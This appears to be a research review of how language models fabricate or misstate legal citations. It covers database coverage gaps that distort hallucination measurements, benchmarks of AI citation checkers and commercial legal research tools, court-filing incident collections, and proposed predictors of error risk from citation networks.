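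This bias can affect studies in which the model chooses what to cite. Liu and colleagues reduced it in their drafting test by checking Westlaw as well as CourtListener. The bias doesn't explain the Supreme Court's advantage in the audit by Dahl and colleagues, because they took their cases from a database.

### What American databases contain

Free Law Project estimated in 2023 that CourtListener had more than 99.9% of the precedential case law published in the United States. CourtListener has since grown to over 10 million opinions, according to Free Law Project's *CourtListener Research and Awareness Website*. The Caselaw Access Project is smaller, with 6.7 million cases that Harvard's law library scanned from about 40 million pages between 2013 and 2018, according to Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Caselaw Access Project* page. The catalogue entry for Harvard Law School's *Caselaw access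 project* says it covers 1658 to 2020 but excludes most lower court decisions.

Most decisions of the federal courts of appeals are unpublished, meaning the court did not select them for the official reporter. U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*, which omits the Federal Circuit, lists 24,318 opinions and orders in appeals decided on the merits in the year to September 2025, of which 85.9% were unpublished. The share was 71.1% in the D.C. Circuit. Lawyers can still cite unpublished decisions, and many are available on Westlaw or its competitor Lexis.

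Even those commercial databases have large gaps. In *Missing Decisions* (2021), McAlister compared them with the courts' statistics and found that, in most circuits, at least a quarter of merits decisions never reached Westlaw or Lexis. McAlister (2023) adds that thousands of the decisions missing each year come from appeals by people without lawyers. A response, *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, points out that the 2021 estimate is based on summary tables and leaves out the Federal Circuit.

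Decisions missing from every database probably cause few false alarms, because neither lawyers nor models are likely to have seen them. Decisions that are on Westlaw but not in free databases are a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appellate briefs written before chatbots, and CourtListener could not match 2,854 of them. It therefore covered about 90% of the citations lawyers used, far below 99.9%. Most of the unmatched citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers, and CourtListener may have some of those opinions without their commercial numbers.

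A failed lookup is also ambiguous. The tool described in Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* returns the code 404 when it recognises the format of a citation but finds no match. The documentation's example is 1 U.S. 200, which doesn't exist, but a real case missing from CourtListener would produce the same code. A citation to a page in the middle of an opinion can also produce it. The tool found nothing at 130 S. Ct. 608, which is part of a Supreme Court opinion that begins at page 599.

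Products built on the tool can label a citation invalid when the tool has only failed to find it. For LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), a reviewer added a couple of fake citations to an old appellate brief and ran it through one such product. The product caught the fakes but also marked as invalid a number of citations that the reviewer knew to be valid.

Results can also change with the date of the check. When the tool launched, *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* (Lissner, 2024) described a database of nearly ten million citations. The database now has 18.1 million. Some of the new citations may be second or third citations for cases it already had, but these also allow lookups that once failed to succeed.

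### The same answers checked against two databases

In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) measured the effect of coverage by changing the database while keeping the answers the same. He asked four commercial models 100 questions each about Ukrainian law. Software extracted their citations to the constitution and sixteen legal codes, then looked them up in a citation graph built from court decisions. The graph contains an article only if at least one of those decisions cites it.

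He used two versions of the graph, built about ten weeks apart from the same national register. The sparse version had about 467,000 citation records from roughly 33,000 decisions, and the dense version had 331 million from 58 million. The table shows the average share of an answer's citations that were missing from each version.

| Model | Missing from sparse graph | Missing from dense graph |
|---|---|---|
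| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 17.8% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 20.9% | 1.1% |

The apparent error rate fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1% without any change in the answers. Differences between areas of law also disappeared. Nova Pro seemed to get 54% of its family law citations and 51% of its labour law citations wrong when checked against the sparse graph, but only 0% and 1% when checked against the dense graph. Ovcharov notes that the false pattern was easy to explain in legal terms, for example by saying that family disputes seldom reach the highest court.

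The sparse graph mostly lacked rarely cited articles. If a collection contains a random share p of all citation records, and k records name a given article, then

chance that the graph contains the article = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The sparse graph had roughly 0.15% of the records, so an article with 100 citations has a 14% chance of appearing in it, one with 1,000 a 78% chance, and one with 10,000 is almost certain to appear. *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (Ovcharov, 2026) found that citation counts in Ukraine are heavily skewed. Anyone who used such a graph to check citations would therefore find more apparent errors on obscure law, however accurate the model was.

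To test this explanation, Ovcharov randomly removed records from the dense graph in a simulation until it was as small as the sparse one. The resulting scores were within 0.018 of the sparse graph's on average. The graph needed 9.6 million records, about twenty times as many as the sparse version, before all four scores came within 0.05 of their final values. He did not simulate growth court by court or year by year, which is how real collections expand.

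He also compared unmatched citations with a separate register built from the text of the statutes. The sparse graph had flagged 54 distinct citations from a fifth system, which searches court decisions before answering, and all 54 were real. He left this system out of the main comparison because it searches the same register that the graph comes from, so the graph would tend to contain whatever the system cited.

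The four models produced only four citations that were missing from the dense graph. Two were invented, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. The third was a real article that no decision in the collection cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, Article 261 of the Labour Code, which may have been repealed.

The dense graph's low error rates probably understate the true rates. The graph contains some impossible article numbers, so a fake citation could match one and pass as real. The software also ignored citations to laws outside the codes and the constitution. In the Thai test by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, most invented citations named a law that did not exist, and Ovcharov's method would miss nearly all errors of that kind.

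Neither graph gave a reliable ranking of the models. Claude Haiku came first against the sparse graph and third against the dense one. When Ovcharov repeatedly resampled the 100 questions, no two models differed significantly at any graph size. A larger set of questions might reveal real differences.

Ovcharov reports that the sparse half of the experiment can't be reproduced because routine maintenance overwrote that graph. The graph's record count comes from the first version of the paper, which wrongly described the graph as containing about 100 million decisions, the size of the whole register. Its decision count is a later estimate. He has released the answers and the dense graph's list of provisions, so others can repeat the dense half and approximate the sparse one.

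Ovcharov expects the problem to be worse for case law, where coverage is patchier, but he has not tested this.

### Telling missing cases from invented ones

The simplest remedy is to label unmatched citations "unverifiable" instead of "fabricated". Naboulsi used this label for legal citations that CourtListener could not match, and excluded state courts from the questions because CourtListener lacks many of their unreported decisions. A study can then report the fabrication rate as a range, counting all unverifiable citations first as real and then as fake. In the hypothetical example, the range is 0–5.95% for famous cases and 0–24% for obscure ones. These ranges overlap, so they give no evidence that the model invents obscure cases more often.

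Leaving out unverifiable citations can introduce a different bias, because they are more common in some subjects than in others. Naboulsi's main analysis dropped responses that cited only unverifiable sources. This removed about 6–8% of responses to obscure legal questions, depending on the training stage, which was roughly thirty times the rate in science. Counting those responses as fabrications instead did not change the study's conclusions.

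A researcher can also look for positive evidence that a citation is false. The invented *Varghese* opinion was cited to a page inside another case, and the fake Housing Code article was numbered past the end of the code. This evidence doesn't depend on whether the database contains the cited authority.

A second source helps if its gaps differ from those of the first. In a sample of 50 citations, Naboulsi's database lookups agreed with human labels only 46% of the time. Adding an AI judge that could search the web raised agreement to 96%, but calling every citation real would have scored 88%. On a later sample with more fakes, the full process was right about 72% of the time, compared with 55% for calling every citation real.

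Checking every unmatched citation by hand takes a lot of work, but checking a random sample from each group of cases is enough to correct the rates. In the hypothetical example, checking 200 unmatched obscure citations would turn up about 42 fakes, or 21%. Multiplying 21% by the measured rate of 24% gives the true rate of about 5%. Human checkers can't settle every citation, and Liu and colleagues left several from pre-chatbot briefs undecided, including an *Ellis v. State* at "353 S.E.2 19".

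Ovcharov recommends publishing the database's size and collection date with every score. For American law, coverage by court and period would be more useful, because a high overall figure can hide large gaps, such as the absence of all cases after 2020. Researchers could estimate coverage by looking up citations from old briefs and calculating the share found for each court and decade. The estimates might be too high for obscure cases, since lawyers tend to cite cases they can find easily.

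### How well AI checkers do

LePhantomCite, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests whether AI can find citation errors. Of its 1,300 passages, 1,000 come from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers inserted errors into half of those. The other 300, taken from Dahl and colleagues' data, are models' statements of what a case held. Originally, 115 of the 300 were labeled correct because the model had not contradicted itself. After checking them in Westlaw, Liu and colleagues accepted only 42, so the consistency test had missed many false answers.

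The models could search CourtListener, read opinions and search the web. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without these tools. But only 40.8% of the items it flagged were real errors, which gave it an F1 score of 55.0%. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, found fewer errors (62.8%) but was right about 76.1% of the items it flagged. Its F1 score of 68.8% was the highest in the study.

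| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Opus 4.8 | Found by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

The perfect scores for non-existent citations probably overstate how well models would catch fakes that occur in practice. The researchers made these citations from reporters that do not exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". CourtListener's lookup tool has a separate code for unknown reporters, so it can identify such a citation as invalid. ChatGPT's invented citations in *Mata* named real reporters, which makes a fake much harder to tell from a real case that is missing from the database.

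The test set also included 132 real citations that CourtListener could not match. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 11%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of them through other sources. For example, it could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, in CourtListener, but a web search found a federal court document that cited it. This method depends on someone else having cited the case, so even a careful AI checker may wrongly flag obscure cases more often than famous ones.

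Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to find, largely because free databases often lack the printed page numbers. Of the opinions the models retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. For many cases, only Westlaw and Lexis have this information, and people without lawyers are the least likely to have access to them. Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers can charge up to $100 per search.

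CanLII is a free alternative in Canada, and its coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. One Canadian tribunal wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". For older Canadian cases, a failed search is weaker evidence that the case is fake.

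## Commercial research tools and court filings

Lawyers with Westlaw or Lexis subscriptions can now use AI tools that search those databases before answering. If models fail on obscure cases mainly because their training data contains little about them, retrieval should remove most of the disadvantage, as long as the search finds the right case.

### Obscure cases in tools that search

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial legal research tools on 202 questions about American law in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, which Thomson Reuters offers on the Westlaw platform, searches only guides written by the company's own lawyers. GPT-4 answered the same questions without searching any documents. The researchers registered the questions in advance and graded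 every answer by hand.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, so the rates cover much more than fabrication. An answer counted as incomplete if it was unresponsive or gave no source for its main claims.

| Type of question | Questions | GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | 34 | 16 | 27 | 11 |
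| Specific to a place or time | 70 | 34 | 13 | 29 | 18 |
| False premise | 22 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Facts about a case | 30 | 17 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| All hallucinations | 202 | 87 (43%) | 34 (17%) | 66 (33%) | 34 (17%) |
| Incomplete answers | 202 | 17 | 37 | 51 | 128 |

Practical Law's low hallucination rate is misleading because most of its answers were incomplete. Among complete answers, the rate was 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw, 46% for Practical Law and 47% for GPT-4. The comparison may also slightly disadvantage GPT-4 because it was prompted not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

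The 30 questions about facts are the closest thing in the study to a test of obscurity. They ask for the citation, year or author of cases that the researchers picked at random from CourtListener, and most cases picked this way are obscure. GPT-4 hallucinated on 17 of the questions and answered 9 correctly. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 1 and answered 15 correctly, and Westlaw hallucinated on 5 and answered 2 correctly. The other answers were incomplete. Retrieval mostly replaced wrong answers with incomplete ones, and only Lexis+ AI gave more correct answers than GPT-4.

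When asked for ten reporter citations, GPT-4 got none right and Lexis+ AI got five right. Westlaw got one right and four wrong, but those four may not be fabrications, because the graders rejected any citation that lacked a required element, such as the court.

Magesh and colleagues believe that Lexis+ AI and Westlaw had access to every document they needed, so gaps in coverage probably don't explain the incomplete answers. The obscurity of the cases may not explain them either, since Westlaw also gave incomplete answers to 13 of 20 questions about how one Supreme Court case treated another. The study has no matching set of questions about famous cases for comparison.

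Among the questions about a particular place or time, ten concern the local procedural rules of individual federal district courts, and thirty concern issues that the Supreme Court decided between 2000 and 2019. GPT-4 hallucinated on six of the ten local questions but only seven of the thirty Supreme Court questions, as one would expect of a model relying on its training text. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on none of the local questions and seven of the Supreme Court questions.

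This suggests that retrieval can remove the disadvantage of obscure law, but the evidence is thin. There were only ten questions, and a local rule often contains a plain answer, such as a number of days, while a Supreme Court holding takes more interpretation. Westlaw gave complete answers to only four of the local questions, and three of those answers contained hallucinations. The study does not break down its results by circuit, decade or citation count.

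### Why retrieval still fails

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could look for the causes of each hallucination by comparing the documents with the answer. Some hallucinations had more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
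| The model reasoned badly or misread a source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude" to answer a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", an unrelated doctrine about mistakes of fact in criminal law. It also used a case about tax court deadlines to answer a question about bankruptcy deadlines. Westlaw cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held.

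Search tools usually look for similar wording, which is a poor guide to a case's authority. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*. The case is real, but a different judge wrote the opinion, and only one decision outside the case's own history has cited it. A closed-book model tends to name famous cases too often, while a search tool can present a rarely cited case as important. The citation count would have been a useful warning about the case's weight, but not about whether it exists.

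Well-known rules can also cause errors. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may apply a rule that appeared often in its training data even when the retrieved text contains an exception. For example, Lexis+ AI described the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. The tool cited a real case that had not itself been overturned, but that case described the old standard.

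Westlaw sometimes repeated a statement from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues think the software may add citations after it writes the text and leave out cases that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, the least reliable statements are the ones without a citation, and neither a citation checker nor a citation count would help detect them.

### Later tests of commercial tools

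*VLAIR*, an October 2025 report from the benchmarking company Vals AI, compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT with web search. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. The legal products scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products scored an average of six points higher on the quality of their sources.

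Scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall. Only one of those questions asked about all 50 states, though LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* describes the result as a drop on 50-state surveys. The drop is weak evidence about obscure jurisdictions. If a tool is right about any one state 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right about both of two states only 64% of the time, so a drop of this size could come simply from asking about more states.

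Vals AI also told the products which jurisdiction to search, removing a step where they might have failed on less prominent ones. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing. The results therefore can't show whether the products Magesh and colleagues tested have improved.

The University of North Carolina's law library tried the multistate survey tools in Westlaw and Lexis on claims for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The alternative terms they generated differed between the two platforms and even between entries in the same survey. An apparent gap between two states could therefore come from how the tool searched.

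LLRX also describes a trial by Schwarcz and colleagues with 127 law students. Students who used Vincent AI, a retrieval tool, produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval introduced hallucinations into their work.

More recently, the legal AI company Harvey tested AI-written briefs, letting models search CourtListener in part of the testing. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cited cases were real, so checking that they exist would not catch these errors.

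### Collections of court filings

Court records supplement tests on chosen questions by showing some of the errors that people have actually filed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such incidents since April 2025. It contained 2,184 cases by October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software vendor. Hicks adds that most cases involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve lawyers.

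Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, normally includes a case when a court or tribunal finds or implies that a party relied on invented material; an opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and calls this a judgment call. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) cautions that the details of data collection are not openly documented.

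The Princeton collection, by Liu and colleagues, has more than 1,000 filings from lawyers and people representing themselves. The researchers merged their own cases with Charlotin's, so the two collections overlap and aren't independent evidence. The share of incidents involving people without lawyers has risen every year.

National counts are smaller. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) lists confirmed and suspected cases together. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) reports 111 Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations.

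About 68% of the cases in Charlotin's database are American, probably because of how many people go to court in the United States, how many use AI, and how easily Charlotin can find the decisions. This doesn't mean that models are worst at American law. In the *Place Matters* test, they made fewer errors about Los Angeles than about London or Sydney.

An analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 American cases from the database in which lawyers had filed suspected or proven AI errors. Solo practices and small firms made up 90% of the law firms involved, and 56% of the cases involved the plaintiff's lawyers. Half of the decisions that identified a tool identified some version of ChatGPT. Small firms may check less carefully or lack access to good databases, but they may also file more of the documents in which such errors come to light. ChatGPT's share is also weak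 evidence of its error rate without a figure for how many lawyers use it.

### Where the invented cases claim to come from

Nobody appears to have published a systematic breakdown of the invented citations themselves by court, reporter or year. Individual examples do not point in one direction:

| Where the party filed | Invented authority |
|---|---|
| Federal trial court, California | *United States v. Harris*, 761 F. Supp. 409, supposedly a 1991 trial court decision from Washington, D.C. |
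| Federal trial court, Arizona | Opinions under the names of three federal judges in Arizona |
| State appeals court, Florida | Numerous Florida cases |
| Constitutional Court, Spain | Nineteen decisions of the Constitutional Court itself |

Cronkite News (2025) reports the Arizona case, in which the judge ordered the lawyer to write to the three judges. The other three cases come from Charlotin.

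The Spanish case shows that invented authority doesn't always carry the name of a low or obscure court. In three of the four examples, the fake cases supposedly came from the place or court where the party was arguing. This may be because people ask for local authority, in which case the request determines which court the model names. Four examples are too few to establish the pattern, but it suggests a problem with breaking down invented cases by court. A finding that 80% of them carried trial court citations would be informative only if trial court decisions made up a smaller share of the real citations in the same filings.

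Courts and publishers sometimes hide the evidence that such a study would need. Lee quotes a British tribunal decision that withheld the names of the suspected fakes, in case a language model later read the decision and repeated them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how two legal databases dealt with a fake case that a court had reproduced in its opinion. The databases removed the text, added disclaimers and inserted the fake case as an image.

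These precautions make invented citations harder to collect, but they also protect citation checking. If a case is missing from CourtListener, a checker such as GPT-5 may still accept it because a court document cites it. A fake case that a judge quotes in a sanctions order could therefore pass, unless the checker reads why the judge quoted it.

### Why counts of filings are not error rates

The number of known incidents depends on at least three quantities:

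known incidents = N × e × d

Here N is the number of AI-assisted filings, e is the share that contain invented material, and d is the share of those filings that a court detects and a database records. Suppose that in one year N is 10,000, e is 10% and d is 20%, which gives 200 recorded incidents. If the next year's figures are 50,000, 4% and 30%, there are 600 recorded incidents, three times as many, even though the error rate has fallen by more than half.

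Researchers do not know how many court filings are drafted with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that, among the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, the share with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated the detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, which were written by people who had failed to check their citations. Careful users may edit AI text more heavily, so a detector calibrated this way could miss much of their work.

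The detection rate, d, is also unknown and probably varies with how obscure the cited authority is. A judge may well notice an unfamiliar Supreme Court decision on a subject that comes up every week, but an invented trial court order looks like thousands of real ones, and failing to find it is weak evidence that it is fake. Court records may therefore underrepresent fakes attributed to obscure courts, and they surely underrepresent misstatements of real cases, which are harder to catch.

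Another problem is that invented material doesn't always come from AI. Liu and colleagues mention a made-up citation in a Puerto Rico case from 2009, long before chatbots. Stanford HAI is therefore too confident when it assumes that AI must have been used in the cases in Charlotin's database because the mistakes are so bad. The lawyer who cited *United States v. Harris* denied using AI, and the Spanish court said the origin of its nineteen fakes was irrelevant because the lawyer had a duty to check them.

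The Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a similar denial in *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026. A lawyer in a criminal appeal cited two nonexistent cases in her brief. She admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain where they came from, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court struck the citations and the related arguments and referred her for possible discipline. It did not decide where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) found that the Axis Intelligence incident tracker listed the case as an AI failure, contrary to its own rule against including false citations of unknown origin.

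This kind of misclassification may not be rare. For *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS*, the software vendor Filevine selected 103 federal cases in which lawyers had filed problematic citations. It then excluded nine because the court had found no AI hallucination. In most of those nine, the court found only a misquotation or an accidental misattribution. Counting all 103 would have overstated the number of AI errors by at least 9%, even before considering cases like *Smith*, where the court left the question open.

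## Building a predictor from citation structure

An invented case such as *Varghese* is not in the citation network, so predicting errors involves two separate tasks. Case-level prediction estimates the risk that a model will get something wrong about a known real case. Question-level prediction estimates the risk that a model will invent a case when asked for authority. It has to rely on the request and on real cases about the same issue.

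*When Not to Trust Language Models* made a similar distinction for trivia. It tried to predict what a model had memorised from the popularity of a question's subject and the type of fact it asked for, without using the answer. Leaving out the answer loses some information. *LMEnt* (2025) found that the number of training passages mentioning both the subject and the answer tracked a model's accuracy better than page views of the subject did.

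### Predicting errors about a real case

Logistic regression is a natural choice for case-level prediction because it turns several variables into one probability. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × citations + β₂ × PageRank + β₃ × court level + β₄ × jurisdiction + β₅ × age + β₆ × age² + β₇ × name ambiguity

| Variable | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Citations | ln(1 + number of later opinions that cite the case) |
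| PageRank | Logarithm of the raw score |
| Court level | Trial, appeals or supreme court, with a separate coefficient for each |
| Jurisdiction | Circuit or state, with a separate coefficient for each |
| Age | Years since the decision, plus the square of that number so that risk can be high for both very old and very new cases |
| Name ambiguity | ln(1 + number of other cases with the same or nearly the same name) |

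If β₁ is −0.5, a tenfold increase in a case's citations multiplies the odds of an error by about 0.32, so a risk of 50% falls to 24%. The predictor also needs a term for the type of question, because a language model may name an opinion's author correctly but get its page number wrong.

The variables must go into the regression together because they are correlated. Suppose language models are wrong about 20% of well-cited cases and 60% of obscure ones at every court level. If 90% of a Supreme Court sample is well cited but only 10% of a district court sample is, the error rates will be 24% and 56%. A regression on court level alone would find a large effect, and adding citation count would reduce that effect to zero. A researcher could fit the joint regression to the responses that Dahl and colleagues released. The sample would need plenty of well-cited district court opinions and obscure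 Supreme Court ones, or the regression could barely separate the two effects.

In Li's test of 345 computer scientists, on average 7% of models recognised a researcher with fewer than 100 citations, compared with 59% for a researcher with at least 10,000. But citations and the h-index, another measure based on citations, together explained only about 35% of the variation in recognition. Low counts predicted poor recognition more reliably than high counts predicted good recognition. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations had a recognition rate above 15%, while many with over 10,000 had rates below 25%.

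Name ambiguity explained some of the variation that citation count did not. With citation count controlled, the recognition rate was 22.6% for researchers with common East Asian names and 44.6% for those with distinctive ones. Cases called *United States v. Smith* may have the same problem. Li also found that some unrecognised researchers had high citation counts only because a database had credited them with their namesakes' work. A legal study should therefore match cases by reporter citation, not by name.

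Fame outside the citation network matters too. Researchers associated with a very popular software tool or a dedicated Wikipedia page had recognition rates of at least 86%, regardless of their citations. A case that gave its name to a rule, such as *Miranda*, may have a similar advantage. Page views of a case's Wikipedia article would be a sensible extra variable, although most cases don't have one.

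Because citation structure probably says more about recall than about guessing, it may help to split the risk in two:

P(wrong answer) = P(model can't recall the answer) × P(model answers anyway)

The same citation count can mean very different risks of a wrong answer, depending on the model. On Li's three most obscure tiers, when GPT-4.1 did not give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 98–99% of the time and otherwise declined. In the same situation, the smaller GPT-5 models gave a wrong answer only 3–4% of the time. If a model had an 80% chance of failing to recall a case, those rates would put the risk of a wrong answer at about 78% for GPT-4.1 and 3% for a small GPT-5 model.

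### Predicting an invented case from the question

For question-level prediction, the main variable could be the number of well-cited authorities on the issue in the relevant jurisdiction. Call this number A, and let n be the number of authorities the user asks for. The regression could be

ln(p / (1 − p)) = γ₀ + γ₁ × ln(1 + A) + γ₂ × max(0, n − A) + γ₃ × court level requested + γ₄ × uncertainty allowed

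Here p is the probability that the response contains at least one invented authority. The third term measures the shortfall of well-cited cases. If a user asks for five cases and only two are well cited, the model has to find the other three among obscure cases, invent them, or respond that it can't find them. The last term is 1 if the prompt explicitly allows the model to express uncertainty and 0 otherwise.

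A question about warrantless car searches in New Jersey would have a high A. Schwartz's question in *Mata*, about bankruptcy and the Montreal Convention's time limit, may have had an A of zero. If so, the shortfall equaled the number of cases he asked for.

To measure A, a researcher has to decide what counts as the same issue, how many citations make a case well cited, and whether to include binding decisions from higher courts. The researcher could set the cutoff at 20 citations, for example, and check whether the results change at 10 or 50. A should be calculated before the researcher sees the model's response, to avoid defining the issue in a way that fits the result. Gaps in a database can also make A too low. Ovcharov showed that such gaps can make real citations look invented, so A and the measured fabrication rate should come from different sources where possible.

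Nobody appears to have built this predictor for law. Its main assumption is that well-known authorities near an issue give the language model something real to cite. But they could also make invention more likely by giving it more names and phrases to combine into a plausible fake.

### Testing on unseen courts and newer models

A predictor can look accurate because it has learned the peculiarities of its sample. To guard against this, the researcher can leave out whole courts, for example by fitting the regression on ten circuits and testing it on two others. The jurisdiction coefficients don't apply to courts outside the training data, so the researcher would have to replace them with something measurable, such as the number of opinions the court has published. All questions about one case should also be kept together, in either the training set or the test set.

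The predictor should also face models released after the ones used to build it, since the relation between obscurity and error may change.

Evaluating the predictor requires two measures. The first, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), measures discrimination. It is the probability that the predictor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

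AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a newer model makes a tenth as many errors but still fails mostly on the same cases, AUROC may stay high while every predicted risk is about ten times too large. A calibration check would detect this by comparing the predicted risks with the actual error rates. If the risks are all too high or too low by a similar factor, a small sample of the new model's answers may be enough to re-estimate β₀.

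The pooled AUROC could also be high only because the predictor distinguishes Supreme Court cases from district court cases. Reporting it separately for each court level would show whether the predictor can rank cases from the same level. The extra variables are justified only if the full regression outperforms one that uses citation count alone.

### Citation count or PageRank?

A raw citation count may predict a model's recall of a case as well as PageRank does, since even an obscure opinion that cites the case repeats its citation. No published test appears to compare the two measures. The audit by Dahl and colleagues found that errors fell around the 90th percentile, but it measured that fall against PageRank alone.

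Evidence from other networks suggests that the choice between PageRank and in-degree often makes little difference. *How to make the top ten* found that the two measures give very similar information about web pages, especially the most popular ones. *Discovering author impact* (2010) cites an earlier estimate that their correlation among scientific papers is about 0.9. *Do PageRank-based author rankings outperform simple citation counts?* (2015) found no evidence that PageRank was better than citation counts at identifying prestigious computer scientists.

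Citation count and PageRank differ more when citation counts are low. *Discovering author impact* found an overall correlation of only 0.47 in its network of authors, and authors with the same low citation count had widely varying PageRank scores. Most court cases have few citations, so PageRank could add useful information about them, or mostly noise.

A direct test would take cases with exactly five citations each and check whether errors become less common as PageRank rises. A regression on both citation count and PageRank would be harder to interpret, because the coefficients of closely correlated variables can be unstable even when the predictions are good. It is better to remove each variable in turn and see whether the predictions get worse.

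Both measures may only loosely track how often a fact appears in text. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared in-degree in a graph of facts with the number of mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles and found a correlation of only 0.41. The correlation should be stronger in law, because each link in a citation network is itself text that names the case.

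### Predictions from neighbouring facts

A predictor could also use what a model knows about related cases. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge graphs in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge*. The nodes in these graphs are entities such as people or drugs, and the links are facts about them. The researchers turned each fact into a sentence and asked five language models whether it was true. They scored each entity by the share of its facts that the model accepted.

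Entities with more links generally had higher scores, though the relationship was weak in a graph built from Wikipedia. Linked entities also tended to have similar scores, a pattern called homophily. The researchers then trained a graph neural network, which combines information about an entity and its neighbours, to predict the scores of entities it had not seen. Its accuracy, defined as 1 minus the average absolute error, was 76–87% across five graphs. Neural networks that ignored the neighbours achieved 70–86%.

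Adding neighbours helped less than the 87% might suggest. One network that ignored neighbours received only an arbitrary label for each entity, so it could do little more than guess an average score for an unseen entity. It still reached 70–84%, and adding neighbours improved that by two to seven points. When the input described each entity in words, neighbours added only one to three points.

The scoring method also produces some of the homophily, because linked entities share facts. If an entity's only fact links it to an entity with two facts, that fact determines all of the first entity's score and half of the second's, so the two scores can't differ by more than 0.5, whatever the model knows. All the statements also came from the graphs and were presumably true, so a model inclined to answer "true" would look knowledgeable.

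A follow-up by Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, compared each entity's real neighbours with the same number of entities drawn at random. The real neighbours had scores more similar to the entity's own. But the random entities share no facts with that entity and may be much less popular, so shared facts or similar popularity could still explain the result.

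The follow-up also tested whether the predictions could help choose facts for further training. The researchers could choose 4,000 facts and wanted as many as possible to be unknown to two small models. They checked a fifth of the facts directly and used the results to choose the rest. With the graph network, 61.2% of the chosen facts were unknown, a modest improvement over 57.4% for a network that ignored neighbours and 54.4% for random choice.

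Sahu and colleagues suggest extending their method to citation networks but have not tried it. For law, a researcher could ask a model about a fifth of the cases in a network and predict its knowledge of the rest from the cases they cite and the cases that cite them. Cases linked by citation often share a subject, so this might reveal that a model knows little about, say, probate law, even where individual probate cases have many citations. To make predictions for a particular question, the researcher could ask the model about known authorities on the issue and use its accuracy in place of A.

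In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) tried to predict, for each question, whether a small Llama model should search before answering, without running the model. They used 27 features, including how many graph links and page views the question's entities have and how often those entities appear in text. The method needed little compute, and they report that it performed about as well as methods based on the model's uncertainty.

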